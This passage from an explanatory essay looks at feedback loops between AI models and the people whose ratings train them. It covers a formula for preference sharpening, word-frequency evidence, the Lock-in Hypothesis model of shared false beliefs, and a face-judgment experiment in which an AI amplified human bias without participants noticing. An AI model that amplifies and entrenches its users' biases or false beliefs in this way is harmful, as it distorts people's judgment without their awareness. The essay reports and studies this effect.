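
and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose a raw model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If α equals λ, γ is 2 and the share of the first joke rises to 69%. If α is four times λ, it rises to 88%. Both formulas assume perfect training, so they show what could happen more reliably than how much does.

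Real models offer some support. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Llama and found that the raw version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, while the version trained on human feedback used it 51.4 times. The second version had also received other training, but they consider human feedback the most plausible cause.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when people learn from an AI that is also learning from them. Each person makes her own observations, tells the AI what she believes and hears its view. She treats that view as independent evidence, although it already includes her opinion, so she counts the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from her strengthened belief and passes it on to everyone else.

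In this model, N people settle on a false belief if

N × t₁ × t₂ > 1

where t₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion and t₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. The condition looks easy to meet for a chatbot with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to any one source as a group grows. Fact-checking and knowledge that an AI gains without human opinions also work against the loop, and the model leaves them out.

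Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real conversations with ChatGPT. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some releases of new GPT versions and stayed lower, which fits the hypothesis, but in other cases it rose. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, so these changes don't show whether the AI narrowed anyone's thinking.

The face experiment comes closest to demonstrating a complete loop. Fifty people judged 53% of the groups of faces to be more sad than happy, although the true share was half. An AI trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as more sad. New participants chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. They then judged each group before seeing the AI's answer. Their rate of "sad" judgments rose to 56.3% while they worked with the AI, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. The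 bias did not grow when human partners replaced the AI.

Participants gave these answers before seeing the AI's opinion of the same faces, so its earlier answers must have caused the change. The researchers report that participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. But participants saw hundreds of explicit AI verdicts in one session on a simple visual task, which is very different from reading AI prose for months and then comparing two answers about insomnia.

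### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have varied how much AI content raters had seen beforehand, measured the labels they then gave to AI answers, and asked whether they noticed an effect. Wu swapped answers after people had chosen and did not test whether repeated exposure changes preferences over time. The labelling experiment varied what workers saw while judging. Juzek and Ward varied the words in the abstracts but not what their raters had read earlier. Existing RLHF data can't be used to study this because it rarely records what raters have seen before, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out.

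How serious the loop would be depends on whether exposure to earlier systems' output changes raters' taste, and that evidence is missing. If it doesn't, training may still exaggerate a preference raters already had, but a developer could compare each new system with the same human standard. If it does, that standard changes too, and each new system could score better partly because earlier ones changed what raters like.
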